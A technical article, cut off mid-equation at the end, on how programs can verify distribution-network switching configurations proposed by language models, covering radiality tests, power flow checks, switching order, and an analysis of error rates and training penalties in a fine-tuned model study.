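# Checking language-model-generated configurations for power distribution networks before use

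## Switching in distribution networks and the task given to language models

A power distribution network consists of the lines, transformers and switches that carry power from the high-voltage transmission system to homes and businesses. Operators can change the path the power takes by opening some switches and closing others. Choosing which switches to open and close is an old optimization problem, and in the past two years or so researchers have also given it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A wrong answer can cut off customers or damage equipment, so the model's proposal has to be checked before anyone acts on it.

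### The network and its switches

A substation takes power at transmission voltage, commonly 35 to 230 kilovolts, and steps it down to a medium voltage. Several circuits, called feeders, carry the power out from there. Wang, in *Introduction to Power Distribution Systems*, a set of university lecture slides, gives 12.47 kilovolts as the most common feeder voltage in North America and about eight miles as the typical length of a main line at that voltage. Smaller branches leave the main line, normally behind a fuse, and transformers near the customers lower the voltage to household level. Engineers treat the network as a graph in which the nodes, called buses, are the points where lines meet or customers connect, and the edges are the lines between them.

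Some lines have a switch, which carries current when closed and breaks the circuit when open. A tie switch is normally open, and closing it joins two feeders or two branches of the same feeder. The network's configuration is the full list of which switchable lines are open and which are closed.

Utilities usually build more lines than they need at any moment and keep some of them open, so that exactly one path leads from the substation to each bus. This configuration is called radial. *On Loss-Minimal Radial Topologies in MV Systems* (Hinneck, Duckheim and colleagues, 2025) notes that medium-voltage networks could run with loops, as transmission networks do. Utilities avoid loops mainly because of faults. A fault is an unintended electrical contact, such as a tree touching a line, and it can draw a very high current. On a radial feeder that current arrives from one side, so a fuse or circuit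 breaker upstream can disconnect the faulted part and leave the rest running. In a network with a loop, one fault may compromise large parts of the network (*Electrical Flows over Spanning Trees*, 2019). Wang lists lower fault currents, easier voltage control and lower cost as further advantages of radial operation. An accidental loop is dangerous even when every customer still has power, because the protective devices are set for a network without loops.

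Restoring supply after a fault is the most visible reason to change the configuration. Davis (2026), in *Electric Utility Distribution and Operations*, describes the standard case of two feeders, each with an automatic switch halfway along, and an open tie switch between them. When a fault occurs in the first half of one feeder, its halfway switch opens to isolate the damage, the tie switch closes, and the customers beyond the fault draw power from the neighbouring feeder. Many utilities automate this sequence. The trade magazine T&D World cites a 2014 US Department of Energy study of five utilities in which automation cut the number of customers interrupted by up to 45% per outage, and the minutes of interruption by up to 51%. However, the neighbouring feeder has to carry the extra load, which can overload it.

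Operators also switch routinely to move load off a heavily loaded feeder, reduce the energy lost as heat in the wires, or take equipment out of service for maintenance. Crews working on a dead line depend on switches that the control room has locked open. A configuration that closed one of these switches would energize the line while the crew was working on it.

### The reconfiguration problem

Cavellucci and Usberti (2026), in *Stochastic Distribution Network Reconfiguration under Load Uncertainty*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Bus 0 is the substation, and buses 1, 2 and 3 serve customers. Four lines form a ring: 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 0–3. At first, line 0–3 is open and power flows along the chain 0–1–2–3. Closing 0–3 creates a loop. Opening 1–2 as well makes the network radial again, for a total of two switching operations.

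Switching can reduce the power lost in the lines. The loss in a line is its resistance times the square of its current. Suppose every line has a resistance of one unit and every customer bus draws one unit of current. In the original chain, the lines carry 3, 2 and 1 units, so the loss is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. After the change, they carry 1, 2 and 1 units, so the loss is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, less than half as much, and the customers still get the same power.

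The general problem has the same shape. In the notation of Christou, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *LLM4DistReconfig*, each line e has a status s_e, which is 1 if the line is closed and 0 if it is open, a current I_e and a resistance R_e. Lines without a switch always have status 1. The task is to choose the remaining statuses so as to

minimize Σ s_e · I_e² · R_e, summed over all lines e,

subject to several constraints. Power generated must equal power demanded (strictly, demand plus the losses themselves). No line may carry more than its capacity, |P_e| ≤ P_e^max. The voltage at every bus n must stay within limits, V_min ≤ V_n ≤ V_max. Finally, the closed lines must form a connected network without loops.

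Christou and colleagues write that last condition as Σ s_e = |N| − 1, meaning that there is one fewer closed line than there are buses. Every radial network meets this condition, but so do some networks that are not radial. If we add a fifth line, 1–3, to the small example and close only lines 0–1, 1–3 and 0–3, the four buses have the required three closed lines, but those lines form a loop and bus 2 has no supply. Hinneck and colleagues state the full theorem, which is that the count guarantees a radial network only if the network is also connected or has no loops. In a network with several substations, the closed lines must form separate trees, one per substation, as in *Coordinated Conservation Voltage Reduction and Network Topology Reconfiguration in Active Distribution Networks* (2026), which also allows at most four switching actions.

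The currents in the formula depend on the statuses, because opening one line sends its current through others. Judging a configuration therefore requires a power flow, the calculation of all voltages and currents from the switch positions and the loads.

### Conventional solution methods

The engineers Merlin and Back first saw in the 1970s that switching could reduce losses. In 1988 Civanlar and colleagues proposed branch exchange, which turns the four-bus example into a procedure. It closes a tie switch, opens another line in the resulting loop, keeps the change if the loss falls, and repeats. Branch exchange is fast, but it stops when no single exchange helps, even though a better configuration may be several exchanges away. Other heuristics, such as genetic algorithms, search more widely but do not guarantee finding the best configuration. The standard exact method is to write the problem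 as a mixed-integer program, with yes/no variables for the switches, which a solver can in principle solve to a proven optimum.

Finding the best switch settings is hard in principle because the number of combinations doubles with every switch, and 30 switches allow more than a billion. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Ito, Kakimura and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Minimization for Electrical Flows over Spanning Trees on Grids*, proved that it remains NP-hard even for networks laid out as a plain grid. For networks with many power sources, *Approximability of Electrical Distribution Network Reconfiguration for General Graphs* (2026) shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a near-optimal answer unless P = NP, though it adds that traditional networks often have a single source.

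Worst-case theorems are a poor guide to any particular city's network, and in practice solvers do rather well. Cavellucci and Usberti took 12 networks of 17 to 10,561 buses and solved 11 of them to optimality within their time limit. Expected losses fell by 32% on average. They used a simplified power flow to choose the switches, then evaluated the result separately. Hinneck and colleagues kept the exact equations, which slowed solving. Their better formulation needed 14 to 27 seconds on four test cases and ran out of time at 15 minutes on a fifth, somewhat larger one. Speed also depends heavily on how the problem is formulated. *Load Block Modeling in Distribution Systems* (2026) assigns its yes/no variables to whole blocks of the network instead of to every object inside them, and solves restoration problems at least ten times faster than the traditional formulation.

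Restoration after a storm is harder than loss reduction because repair crews and mobile generators have to move around during switching. In *LARA*, Warrier, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave an exact solver an hour per decision on a 33-bus network with crews, generators and switching all included. The solver reached the optimum in one scenario out of ten.

### Why use a language model at all

Speed is usually the first reason given for using a language model, and the evidence for it is mixed. In Christou and colleagues' own timings, their model took 36 seconds on a 33-bus network, compared with 5 for a conventional algorithm, and 70 seconds on an 84-bus network, compared with 34. The two took about the same time only at 136 buses, although the paper presents the model as much faster than classical algorithms. Warrier and colleagues make a better case for speed. In their storm scenarios, an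 operator must decide within five minutes, and their model answered in under 20 seconds.

Another argument for using language models is that operators can make requests in plain language. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes operators typing a request and getting back a list of actions that software can read. In *One Request, Multiple Experts* (2025), Yang, Lin and colleagues draw on experience with working networks, where the tools come from different vendors and belong to different departments. An operator may need load data from marketing and an optimizer from dispatch, and few people have mastered both.

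The most persuasive reason to use language models is probably the state of information during an outage. Reports of closed roads and revised damage estimates arrive by the hour, and according to Warrier and colleagues each one requires reformulating a mixed-integer program and restarting it. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026), a restoration benchmark, tests models on measurements, customer calls and fault indicators that may be late, missing or in conflict. A conventional optimizer needs numbers, so it cannot use a customer's phone call directly. Even so, two conventional methods beat the best language model in that benchmark when the reports were noisy.

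### Three roles for the model

Researchers have put language models to work in three quite different positions, and the position determines which mistakes are possible.

In the most direct arrangement, the model writes the configuration itself. Christou and colleagues give their model a text listing the lines, the currently open switches, the voltages and the loads, and it replies with a new list of open lines. One reply for the 33-bus network lists five, starting with the line between buses 14 and 15, and then predicts the voltage at each bus and the total loss. The model generates these predictions as text, without calculating a power flow. A model with this much freedom can break the output format, name a line that does not exist, leave a loop, or cut off a neighbourhood.

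In a narrower arrangement, the model chooses from a prepared list. In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, Chowdhury and Li (2026) have a program work out which actions are available at each moment: reconnecting a load, repairing a line, closing a tie switch or starting a local generator. The model combines entries from a shortlist into plans, and the program rejects anything else, including invented switches. But any open tie switch qualifies for the list, so it is still necessary to calculate whether closing it would overload the next feeder. Warrier and colleagues narrow the model's task further, letting it assign only the repair crews and mobile generators. They leave the switches to a simple program because, they argue, a language model cannot reliably search the combinations.

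The model can also plan the work and call a solver. The system of Yang and colleagues breaks an operator's request into subtasks and hands each to an existing tool, such as an optimizer that minimizes losses. *Grid-Orch* (2026) similarly connects a language model to an established simulator, so the model never estimates a voltage itself. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) illustrates why this helps. When asked about the losses on a circuit, a model working alone gave a wrong figure, while a model with access to a power-flow solver computed the right one. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026), where the task is to restore measurements rather than supply, a mixed-integer program picks the action and the model explains it to the operator. Mistakes can still occur in setting up the problem. If the solver receives the wrong district or date,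 its answer will be correct for those inputs but will not address the operator's request.

### Valid, safe and good

Whatever the model's role, its proposal can be judged separately on validity, safety and quality. It is valid if a program can read it as a configuration and every line it names exists and has a switch. It is safe if carrying it out would not cut off customers, close a loop, energize a fault or a work site, or push any voltage or current past its limit. It is good if it is close to the best available on losses or on customers restored.

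Validity, safety and low losses do not always go together. In the four-bus example, "open line 0–2" is invalid because there is no such line. Closing 0–3 alone is valid but unsafe. Leaving the chain as it was is valid and safe but poor, with a loss of 14 when 6 was achievable. Low losses are no evidence of safety, since opening every switch brings the loss to zero but cuts power to every customer. In a less extreme case, Hinneck and colleagues ran their solver without voltage limits and measured the violations afterwards. One configuration cut losses by 39% but left a voltage 0.0045 per unit (0.45% of the nominal value) outside its limits.

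Subrahmanyam and Choudhary score a plan's quality separately from its safety. Their quality score, regret, is 0 when the plan matches the best one found for that outage and 1 when it is no better than doing nothing. Doing nothing breaks no limit, so it would always pass a check for safety alone.

The questions also differ in difficulty. A program can test a given configuration by reading the list, tracing the closed lines from the substation and running a power flow. To establish that no better configuration exists, it would have to solve the NP-hard problem that the model was supposed to help with. For this reason, most of these systems use some version of the same division of labour, in which the language model makes a proposal and a separate program, the checker, decides whether it may go ahead. Chowdhury and Li include a checker because an unconstrained model may produce invalid actions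 or ignore physical limits. Their program runs a power flow after every action and restores the previous state if the power flow fails to converge or shows a violation.

A rule that the checker enforces in this way is a hard constraint, meaning that no proposal that breaks it gets past the checker. Christou and colleagues also use a weaker method, a penalty during training for each loop and each disconnected part in their model's answers. This makes such answers rarer but does not exclude them.

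Even a hard constraint depends on accurate data. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's checker tests each tie closure on a trial copy of the simulated network, regardless of what the language model concluded from the reports. It requires voltages between 0.90 and 1.10 per unit and equipment loading of at most 100.5%. Because the network is simulated, the checker has access to its true state. A utility's checker has to rely on the network model, a computer copy built from records and measurements. If that copy shows a closed switch as open, the checker tests the wrong configuration.

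## What a program can prove about a proposed configuration

Given a network model and a proposed configuration, a short program can prove which buses would have supply and whether any loop would remain. The checks run in a fixed order because each relies on the one before. For example, a power flow calculation may fail or return meaningless voltages if part of the network has no source.

### Reading the proposal

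The checker first turns the model's reply into a list of switch positions. If the reply lists only the open lines, as pairs of bus numbers, the checker treats every other line as closed. If it cannot read the list, the reply is an improper output and checking stops. The checker should discard any voltages and losses the model predicts and calculate its own.

The program then looks up each pair in the network model. This catches invented lines and sometimes numbering mistakes. The usual test case is a 33-bus feeder that Baran and Wu published in 1989. It has 37 lines, five of which are normally open ties. Some papers number its buses from 1 and others from 0. *Sparsity-leveraging Reconfiguration of Smart Distribution Systems* (2013) numbers them from 0 and lists one configuration with lines 6–7, 9–10, 13–14, 31–32 and 24–28 open. A checker that numbers from 1 would find the first four pairs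 in its model, but they would be the wrong lines. Only 24–28, which does not exist in that numbering, would reveal the mistake.

Each line in the proposal must also have a switch that the operator may use. *Grid-SiPhyR* (2022) treats only eight of the 37 lines as switchable, the five ties and three normally closed lines, so a proposal to open four normally closed lines would fail there. The forbidden switches should also include any that the control room has locked open for a work crew. The program should check for duplicates as well, because a reply that names the same line twice opens one line fewer than it appears to. With the lines stored in a lookup table, these checks take time proportional to the length of the reply.

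### Counting parts and loops

The program now builds the graph of closed lines and runs a breadth-first search from the substation. The search marks every bus that a closed line joins to the substation, then the neighbours of those buses, and continues until it finds nothing new. Any bus still unmarked has no supply. To count the connected parts, k, the program restarts the search from an unmarked bus and repeats this until every bus is marked.

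Union-find, another standard method, begins with every bus in a group of its own and goes through the closed lines one at a time. If a line's two ends are in different groups, the groups merge. If they are already in the same group, that line completes a loop. This also explains the formula for the number of independent loops, meaning the number of lines that someone would have to open to remove every loop:

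loops = closed lines − buses + k.

A network of n buses with no closed lines has n separate parts. Closing a line either merges two parts or completes a loop. Reaching k parts takes n − k merging lines, so every other closed line completes a loop.

Breadth-first search visits each bus once and each line twice, so its running time is proportional to the number of buses plus lines. Union-find is nearly as fast. *Evaluation of Radiality Constraints for Power Distribution Networks* (Belotti, Cavellucci and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks networks of up to 10,560 buses, and an ordinary computer searches a graph of that size in a fraction of a second. *Deep Q-Learning-based Distribution Network Reconfiguration for Reliability Improvement* (2023) instead represents the network as a matrix, with a row for each bus and a column for each line, and tests whether the matrix has full rank. This test is sound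 once the program has confirmed that every bus is connected, but it is generally slower and does not show which bus is dead.

### A slip that the line count misses

One example is the 33-bus feeder, with its buses numbered from 1. Bus 1 is the substation, and the main line runs from there to bus 18. Buses 19 to 22 branch off at bus 2, buses 23 to 25 at bus 3, and buses 26 to 33 at bus 6. The ties are 8–21, 9–15, 12–22, 18–33 and 25–29.

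Suppose a language model proposes to open lines 14–15, 32–33, 7–8, 25–29 and 10–11. That leaves 32 closed lines. The search reaches all 33 buses, so the network has one connected component (k = 1). The number of loops is 32 − 33 + 1 = 0, so the configuration is a valid tree.

Suppose the model mistakenly lists line 13–14 as open instead of 7–8. There are still 32 closed lines, but customers at bus 14 have no power because its only two lines, 13–14 and 14–15, are both open. Line 7–8 is now closed and completes a loop through buses 2–3–4–5–6–7–8–21–20–19 and back to 2. The search finds two parts, and the formula gives 32 − 33 + 2 = 1 loop.

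A dead part and a loop cancel out in the count of closed lines. If a network has one fewer closed line than it has buses and is split into k separate pieces, it has exactly k − 1 loops, so every dead part comes with a loop. Christou and colleagues put this count in their prompt and describe it as mathematically enforcing a tree, but it does so only together with their separate instruction that the network be in one piece.

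### Voltages and currents

A configuration can be a valid tree and still perform poorly. *Open-source implementation of distribution network reconfiguration methods* (Bohigas-Daranas, Gomis-Bellmunt and Prieto-Araujo, 2025) shows two trees on the same 14-bus test network. The tree whose open lines were chosen at random lost 115 megawatts, and its lowest voltage was 0.815 per unit. The tree found by Merlin and Back's method lost 29 megawatts, and its lowest voltage was 0.958 per unit.

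To tell such trees apart, the checker needs a power flow. On a radial network it can use a backward and forward sweep. The backward pass starts at the far ends and adds up the loads, which gives the power that each line must carry. The forward pass starts at the substation, where the voltage is known, and works outward, subtracting the drop along each line. The two passes repeat until the voltages settle, because losses depend on voltages and voltages on losses. A simplified version leaves out the losses and needs only one round. For a line from bus i to bus j, it gives

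V_j² = V_i² − 2(r·P + x·Q),

with everything in per unit. Here r and x are the line's resistance and reactance, P is the ordinary power flowing through it, and Q is the reactive power, which motors and transformers need for their magnetic fields.

A power flow on the 33-bus feeder takes an average of 0.5 to 28 milliseconds, depending on the run. These averages come from dividing the run times that Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues report by the number of power flows in each run.

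The program then compares each voltage with a limit. In North America the usual source is ANSI C84.1, whose Range A allows 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, or 114 to 126 volts on a 120-volt supply. The European standard EN 50160 is looser, requiring that at least 95% of the ten-minute average voltages in a week stay within 10% of nominal. Because these limits are meant to protect the customer, a checker that tests only medium-voltage buses should leave room for the further drop in the local transformer and the low-voltage cables.

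The valid tree from the previous example has near-minimal losses. *Sparsity-leveraging Reconfiguration of Smart Distribution Systems* reports losses of 140.28 kilowatts for this configuration at standard load, compared with 202.68 for the normal one. The lowest possible figure is 139.55, according to Li and colleagues' *Structural Decomposition Approach for Distribution Network Reconfiguration* (2025).

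Even so, the tree violates a minimum voltage limit of 0.95 per unit. The voltage is lowest at bus 32, twelve lines from the substation. With the feeder's standard line and load data, the sum of r·P + x·Q over those twelve lines is 9.44 ohm-megawatts. Dividing by the square of the feeder's 12.66 kilovolts converts this to 0.0589 per unit. If the substation voltage is 1.0, then V² = 1 − 2 × 0.0589 = 0.882 at bus 32, so the voltage there is 0.939. Including the losses that the simplified formula omits lowers it to about 0.938. Buses 29, 30, 31 and 33 are also below 0.95.

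*Minimum switching losses for solving distribution NR problem with distributed generation* (Badran, Mokhlis and colleagues, 2018) reports a lowest voltage of 0.913 per unit in the normal configuration, so a strict checker would reject an improvement and leave the network in a worse state. The proposal would pass under the European band. It would also pass if the substation transformer were set to supply 1.03 per unit, because the same formula would then give 0.971 at bus 32. Whoever writes the checker has to decide whether it may consider such remedies, and whether it should ever accept a proposal just because it improves on the current configuration.

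Simplified equations are risky when a result is close to the limit. The equations that Belotti and colleagues use put the feeder's normal losses at 182 kilowatts, about 10% too low. Leaving out losses also makes voltages look higher than they are, so a bus that the simplified formula puts at 0.951 may be below 0.95. Li and colleagues found that a popular solver formulation also understated the losses, though it picked the right switches. It seems sensible to use fast approximations for searching and the full equations for the final decision.

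The program must also compare the current in each line with that line's rating, because an optimizer may not have done so. Cavellucci and Usberti warn that the power bounds in their own model serve a mathematical purpose and do not replace the equipment's thermal limits.

One power flow also covers only one set of loads, while a configuration may stay in place for hours or months. *Distribution network reconfiguration for operational objectives* (2024) mapped voltage violations for 14 configurations over 96 time steps. Cavellucci and Usberti chose each configuration for three levels of demand at once and included voltage limits in the optimization. Their separate evaluation still found violations, though about 55% fewer than before the switching. A checker should at least test the highest and lowest loads expected while the configuration is in use.

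### Several substations, local generators and islands

With several substations, the number of closed lines must equal the number of buses minus the number of substations. For example, one small network in the benchmark of Belotti and colleagues has 16 buses, three of them substations, and 13 closed lines. A program can still use the single-tree test if it adds an artificial bus and connects it to every substation by an imaginary line with no impedance, as Cavellucci and Usberti describe. If closed lines join two substations, they form a loop through the artificial bus, and the test detects it.

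Local generators make it harder to define a fault. After a storm, a utility may deliberately run a cut-off neighbourhood from its own generator, as an island. The search then finds more than one part even though nothing is wrong. *Radiality Constraints for Resilient Reconfiguration of Distribution Systems* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) instead requires that the network have no loops and that each part contain at most one substation. *Efficient Graph Partitioning under Resource Constraints* (2026) likewise requires every part to be a tree. A checker must also check that each part meant to have power contains a source that can carry its load and hold its voltage without help, which many solar inverters cannot do. It also needs a list of the islands the operator intends, so that it can distinguish them from mistakes.

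Generators also expose a flaw in a rule that many optimization programs use to keep networks radial. The rule gives every bus except the substation exactly one parent, the neighbour that supplies it. A tree satisfies this rule, but so does a ring in which each bus is the parent of the next.

The 33-bus feeder contains such a case. Opening lines 8–9, 15–16, 12–22, 8–21 and 25–29 leaves buses 9 to 15 in a closed ring with no connection to the substation, while the other 26 buses form a tree. Every bus can still have one parent, because each bus in the ring can take the previous one as its parent. The number of closed lines is also correct, at 32. A breadth-first search from the substation reveals the error because it does not reach the seven buses in the ring.

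The flaw does no harm in an ordinary loss-reduction problem. The ring's customers need power but the ring has no source, so the equations that balance supply and demand exclude it. But the equations may balance if there is a generator at bus 12, or if the buses in the ring have no load. *On the Radiality Constraints for Distribution System Restoration and Reconfiguration Problems* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of the single-parent rule in 300 restoration scenarios with local generators on each of two test networks. The rule failed to produce a radial network in 68 scenarios on the 32-bus network and 39 on the 123-bus one.

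The remedy is to make every bus draw one unit of an imaginary commodity that only the designated root of each tree can supply and only closed lines can carry. A detached ring cannot receive any, so the solver must reconnect it. Together with the line count, this requirement guarantees a radial network, and it produced one in all 600 scenarios. The single-parent rule still helps as an addition. On a 135-bus loss-reduction problem, the solver had not finished after ten hours with the commodity and the line count, but took under eight minutes with the commodity and the parent rule.

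Lei and colleagues note drawbacks in two other formulations. Forbidding every loop in advance requires an impractically long list on a large network, and a method based on a second, "dual" graph works only for networks that can be drawn without crossing lines. A checker can avoid all these drawbacks by searching the graph directly, because the configuration it checks is already fixed. The drawbacks matter when a programmer copies a rule from the optimization literature into a checker, or when a solver supplies the replacement for a rejected proposal.

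### Phases and protection

Distribution lines usually carry power on three wires, or phases, and many branches use only one or two of them. Households are not spread evenly across the phases, so one phase can be overloaded while the others have spare capacity. A power flow calculation that treats the three phases as one works with roughly their average. Phase voltages of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.93 average 0.953, which is above the minimum, although every customer on the third phase is below it. *Sparsity-leveraging Reconfiguration of Smart Distribution Systems* therefore sets current and voltage limits for each phase separately. The standard 33-bus feeder has only a single-phase description, so results on it cannot show whether a checker handles uneven loading properly.

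Protection is harder to reduce to a simple test. Engineers choose the fuses, and set the relays that detect a fault and trip a breaker, for one particular tree. In the valid 33-bus proposal, power flows through line 11–12 in reverse. On other feeders, closing a tie may add several miles of line beyond a relay, and a fault at the new far end may draw too little current for the relay to detect. To rule this out, the program has to calculate fault currents for the new configuration and compare them with the relay settings, or accept only configurations that a protection engineer has already approved. Badran and colleagues also require the total output of local generators to stay below the load plus the losses, because power flowing back into the grid may cause protection problems.

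### The order of switching

A configuration describes only the final state of the network. Operators reach it by changing one switch at a time, and any state along the way can cut off customers or overload a line.

Going from the normal 33-bus configuration to the valid tree takes eight operations, closing four ties (8–21, 9–15, 12–22 and 18–33) and opening four lines (7–8, 10–11, 14–15 and 32–33). Line 25–29 is open in both. Badran and colleagues count the possible sequences as t! × t! × 2, where t is the number of switches to open. This gives 1,152 sequences for t = 4 and 28,800 for t = 5.

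Many of these sequences are dangerous. Suppose the operator closes 8–21 and then opens 14–15. Buses 15 to 18 lose their supply and the loop through 8–21 remains, even though both operations are on the list and the line count is back to 32. Each line the operator opens must lie on the loop that the previous closing created. One sequence that works is to close 8–21 and open 7–8, then close 9–15 and open 14–15, then close 12–22 and open 10–11, and finally close 18–33 and open 32–33.

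Badran and colleagues require each switch closing to come before the matching opening, so that no bus loses power in between. This creates a short-lived loop at every other step. Opening first would avoid the loop but leave customers without power until the next switch closes. Both orders produce an intermediate state that breaks a rule that the final state must meet, so the checker needs separate rules for intermediate and final states. For example, it might allow one loop for a few minutes if no line exceeds its rating. It also needs a power-flow method that can handle loops, such as Newton–Raphson, which solves the general network equations by repeated approximation.

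A list of open lines from a language model does not specify the switching order. The program can either find a safe sequence itself, checking up to eight states in this example, or request a sequence from the model and check it.

### What to do when a check fails

Rejecting the proposal is the simplest response, and it is safe as long as the present configuration is safe. This is usually the case when the goal is to reduce losses. During an outage, rejection leaves people without power, so the system needs to offer an alternative.

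A program can repair an error in the graph by closing some lines and opening others. In the faulty configuration described earlier, bus 14 was dead and ten lines formed a loop. Closing either 13–14 or 14–15 restores bus 14, and opening any one of the ten lines removes the loop without disconnecting any bus. That gives 20 possible repairs, all of them valid trees if the switches are usable. Running a power flow for each would take well under a second. Merlin and Back's rule of opening the line that carries the least current is a reasonable shortcut.

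Graph theory guarantees that such a repair exists, but not which of the 20 was intended in the language model's proposal. The repaired configuration is a new proposal, so it has to go through every check again. The operator should also know that the program changed it, especially if the model's explanation still describes the old version.

Exchanges sometimes fix a low voltage too. *Power Distribution Network Reconfiguration for Distributed Generation Maximization* (2024) describes a 33-bus feeder with local generators that could not meet a 0.95 limit in its normal configuration. Opening 3–23 and closing 25–29 brought it within the limit. But exchanges are not guaranteed to work, because a network may have no configuration that satisfies every limit.

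Asking the model again takes little programming effort, and Christou and colleagues build it into their system. The new request can include the exact fault, such as "bus 14 has no supply", which is more useful than only saying that the configuration was rejected. But no later answer is guaranteed to be right, so the program needs a maximum number of attempts and a plan for what to do if they all fail.

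The fallback will often be a conventional solver. On the 33-bus feeder, the fastest formulation that Belotti and colleagues tested found the optimum in under a tenth of a second. On networks of more than 1,000 buses, none of their three formulations proved an optimum within an hour, though the researchers had switched off some of the solver's standard aids. Cavellucci and Usberti did much better with a ten-minute limit. A fallback doesn't need to be a proven optimum. On the unmodified 10,560-bus network, all three of Belotti's formulations ran out of time but still returned a valid configuration with much lower losses than the original.

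For a single error in the graph, an exchange is probably the best fix because it is fast and always produces a tree. When a configuration violates several limits at once, the solver is better than repeated prompting. The checker should also examine the solver's answer, because solvers use approximate equations and sometimes flawed radiality rules.

### Hard constraints and penalties

All of these responses treat a failed check as final. A penalty instead adds to a configuration's score for each violation, and the configuration with the lowest total is chosen. The four-bus ring with one unit of load at each customer bus shows why this cannot guarantee anything. Its best tree has a loss of 6. With all four lines closed, the currents are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the loss is 5. A penalty of 2 per loop raises the ring's score to 7, so the tree is correctly chosen.

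If every load doubles, currents double and losses quadruple, to 24 for the tree and 20 for the ring. With the same penalty, the ring scores 22, so the program picks it over the tree. A larger penalty would work here but fail at some higher load. A hard constraint excludes the ring at any load, because no reduction in losses can offset the violation. Cavellucci and Usberti enforce such a constraint inside their solver. Whenever a candidate contains a loop of, say, ten lines, the solver adds a rule that at most nine of them may be closed, then continues the search.

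Penalties suit matters of preference. The same paper includes an optional penalty for each switching operation, since an extra operation adds wear and takes time but endangers nobody. *Sparsity-leveraging Reconfiguration of Smart Distribution Systems* suggests putting a higher weight on a line under maintenance. This makes the program less likely to use the line, but a crew working on it needs stronger assurance. Penalties applied during training provide even less assurance.

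### What the proof assumes

The graph checks prove facts about the network model, which may differ from the physical network. Suppose a crew left line 12–13 open last week and nobody updated the records. In the valid 33-bus tree, buses 13 and 14 receive their power through that line. The program would count 32 closed lines, reach all 33 buses and find no loops. These results would be correct for the model, but customers at buses 13 and 14 would have no electricity. The power flow calculation also depends on the accuracy of the line impedances, equipment ratings, substation voltage and forecast of every load.

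## Experiments in which the model writes the configuration

The most detailed evidence on how often language models get configurations wrong comes from Christou and colleagues, whose LLM4DistReconfig system writes the full list of open lines itself. They tested two small open-weight models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Both are old for late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models, but the kinds of mistakes they made are still informative.

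### Training on solved examples

The researchers first tried GPT-3, but it could take in only 2,049 tokens (words or fragments of words), too few for the description of a network. Llama 2 could take in about 4,000 and Llama 3.1 about 120,000. They trained a small set of added parameters instead of retraining the whole model. Training Llama 3.1 for thirty epochs (passes through the data) took 285 hours on one graphics processor.

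Utilities rarely publish their network data, so the training examples came from simulation. The researchers took standard test feeders with 33, 69 and 84 buses, varied the loads using smart-meter readings from London households, and used a conventional algorithm to find the best configuration for each case. This gave 17,520 cases per network, the number of half-hours in a year. They trained the model on a third of the combined set. They kept a 37-bus and a 136-bus network out of training to test whether the model could handle networks it had not seen.

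For the three training networks, the test cases differ from the training cases only in their loads. This makes them easier than they look, because whether a configuration is a tree does not depend on the loads. A program that stored one valid list of open lines per network and always returned it would never leave a loop or disconnect a customer. The two unseen networks are therefore the more demanding test. The paper does not compare its model with such a baseline.

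### Rules in the prompt

The first prompts only described the problem, and the model often invented lines or left loops. The researchers then added rules requiring the model to use only lines from the input, keep the network connected and free of loops, and make the number of closed lines one less than the number of buses. The model also had to leave the configuration unchanged if predicted losses would rise, and follow an exact reply format.

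On 500 test cases from the three training networks, Llama 2 produced 481 improper outputs with the second version of the prompt and 331 with the fourth. Adding the penalties described below to the training reduced the number to 208. Extending the training to ten epochs reduced it to 24, or 4.8%.

An improper output is not always dangerous. The term covers both replies that the program could not read and readable replies that name a nonexistent line. Christou and colleagues add that their parser probably rejected some usable replies, and that trailing commas and stray spaces caused trouble early on. One reply printed in the paper lists line 10–11 as 11–10. The two are the same line, but a program that compares the pairs literally would not find 11–10 in the network model.

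The paper also tested four models without fine-tuning, and they failed to give the expected output in most cases. In the printed samples, Llama 3.1 declined the calculation as too complex, and Llama 2 described software for managing user accounts. Fine-tuning taught the reply format, but the comparison does not show how well these models would have chosen switches with an easier reply format.

### What the penalties measure

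During training, the researchers minimized a total loss (an error score, unrelated to power losses) with four terms:

L_total = L_reg + λ₁·L_cycle + λ₂·L_subgraph + λ₃·L_subconfig.

L_reg is the usual training loss for a language model, which is low when the model gives high probability to each token of the correct answer. L_cycle is the number of loops in the proposed configuration. L_subgraph is k − 1, where k is the number of connected parts, so it is zero for a network in one piece. L_subconfig is the number of lines that the model opened and the conventional algorithm did not. The λs are weights whose values the paper does not give.

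The researchers scaled the counts so that none would dominate. They divided the number of loops by the number of available lines, and the other two counts by the number of lines in the model's answer. For an improper output, they set all three penalties to 1.

For example, the faulty 33-bus proposal from the previous section opened 13–14 instead of 7–8, which cut off bus 14 and left a loop. Suppose the algorithm's answer was the tree with the lowest losses at standard load, which opens 7–8, 9–10, 14–15, 25–29 and 32–33. The penalty is then 1/37, or about 0.03, for the loop, 1/5, or 0.2, for the bus without power, and another 0.2 for each of the two wrong lines, 10–11 and 13–14. With equal weights, the score penalizes opening 10–11 instead of 9–10 as much as leaving a bus without power, although that change alone raises losses by only about half a percent.

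Opening all 37 lines, a more extreme case, would black out the entire feeder and score 1.73 (32/37 for disconnected parts plus 32/37 for wrong lines). An unreadable reply scores 3, even though a checker can discard it, so the penalties do not rank mistakes by the harm they would do.

### Whether the penalties can affect training

It is also unclear how these penalties could change what the model learns. Training relies on the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. L_reg has a useful gradient because it depends smoothly on the model's probabilities. To count loops, however, the program has to pick specific tokens, join them into text, extract the line numbers by pattern matching and pass them to a graph library. A tiny change in the parameters almost always leaves the text unchanged, so the count stays the same and its gradient is zero. If the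 program simply adds this count to L_reg, the reported loss goes up but the training is unaffected.

Reinforcement learning offers a way around this. It uses the identity

∇ E[C] = E[C · ∇ log p(reply)],

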